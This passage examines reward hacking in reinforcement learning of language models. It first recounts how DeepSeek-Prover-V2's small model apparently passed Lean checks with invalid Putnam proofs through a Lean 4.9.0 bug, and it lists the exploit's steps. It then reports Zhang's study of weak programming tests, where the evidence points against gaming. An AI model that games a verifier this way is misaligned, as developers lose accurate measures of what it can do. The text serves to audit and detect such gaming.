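*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives a flattering explanation of an unusual result. The paper describes models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

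Ren and colleagues' largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench. A 7-billion-parameter version, working without written reasoning, solved 13 problems that the large model had missed. The small model often used two Lean functions, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, that were absent from the large model's proofs. They presented this use as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and counted 62 problems as solved across the two models.

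Lean users then found that some of the proofs were invalid. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on a Lean forum, that at least three proofs had exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. Two of them were the small model's solutions to Putnam problems. The exploit worked as follows:

1. The proof used a command called `apply?`, which left a placeholder where part of the argument should have been.
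2. The proof also contained a jump between type levels, which `Cardinal.toNat` can produce.
3. Because of the bug, Lean gave no warning about the placeholder and never sent the proof to its kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check.
4. DeepSeek's checking software saw no error and accepted the proof.

The published scores already contained a hint in the table that compares the small model's results with and without written reasoning, at the same number of attempts.

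| Problem set | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniF2F | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| ProofNet | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| ProverBench | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| PutnamBench | 23 solved | 11 solved |

Written reasoning helped on the first three sets but seemed to halve the number of Putnam problems solved. The gain on one set of problems was large and unexpected, and an unusual technique appeared in one model's outputs but not another's. Together, these were a good reason to audit those proofs by hand, since either a new skill or gaming could have produced the pattern.

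Rute points out that a standard Lean command for listing a proof's assumptions would have caught the bug by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. The tool lean4checker is usually the gold standard for checking proofs, but on its own it would have missed this error because Lean never exported the faulty theorem for it to check.

The forum post doesn't show that all 13 extra solutions were false. It also doesn't show how much training had reinforced the exploit, since the model made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and needed only one to pass. The developers could have measured this by counting how often proofs used the exploit at successive stages of training.

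### Leaky tests that did little harm

The opposite mistake is to treat a stable error as gaming. Zhang's study of weak programming tests shows how easily this could happen, although nobody made the mistake there. Zhang trained one group of models on MBPP, the original set with three tests per task, and another on a stronger set with about 105 tests per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and fixed the main comparison and its criteria before collecting the results.

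Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned 8.4 points more reward with the weak tests than with the strong ones. On tasks that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A developer who saw the inflated reward and the errors clustered in the leaky tasks might well conclude that the model had learned to game the tests.

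But the stronger tests improved accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Models in both groups improved during training, so the small difference wasn't simply due to failed training.

Zhang's other checks also gave evidence against gaming. In the Qwen runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the task with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang also examined 11 recurring wrong outputs. Among programs that passed the weak tests, those from untrained models produced 9 of these outputs at least as often as those from trained models did.

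Across the three models Zhang studied, training rewarded only wrong programs in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed. But the mistakes probably varied too much between tasks to spread, unlike a flaw that works on many tasks.

The stronger tests were also flawed. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the Qwen runs that failed the stronger tests and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Others failed because of incorrect tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A developer who counted every disagreement between the two sets of tests as an exploit would have overestimated the problem by roughly a factor of two.

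Replacing the weak tests still made the training reward a more accurate measure of ability, but it would have been a poor choice for someone who expected a much better model. Comparing the trained model's errors with the untrained model's would have shown this before the developer spent money on a large repair.

The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. New runs with two of the models lasted 800 steps instead of 400 and again showed no growth. The evidence was weaker for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, because a four-point rise would have gone undetected about 63% of the time. Larger models could still learn to exploit the same weak tests.
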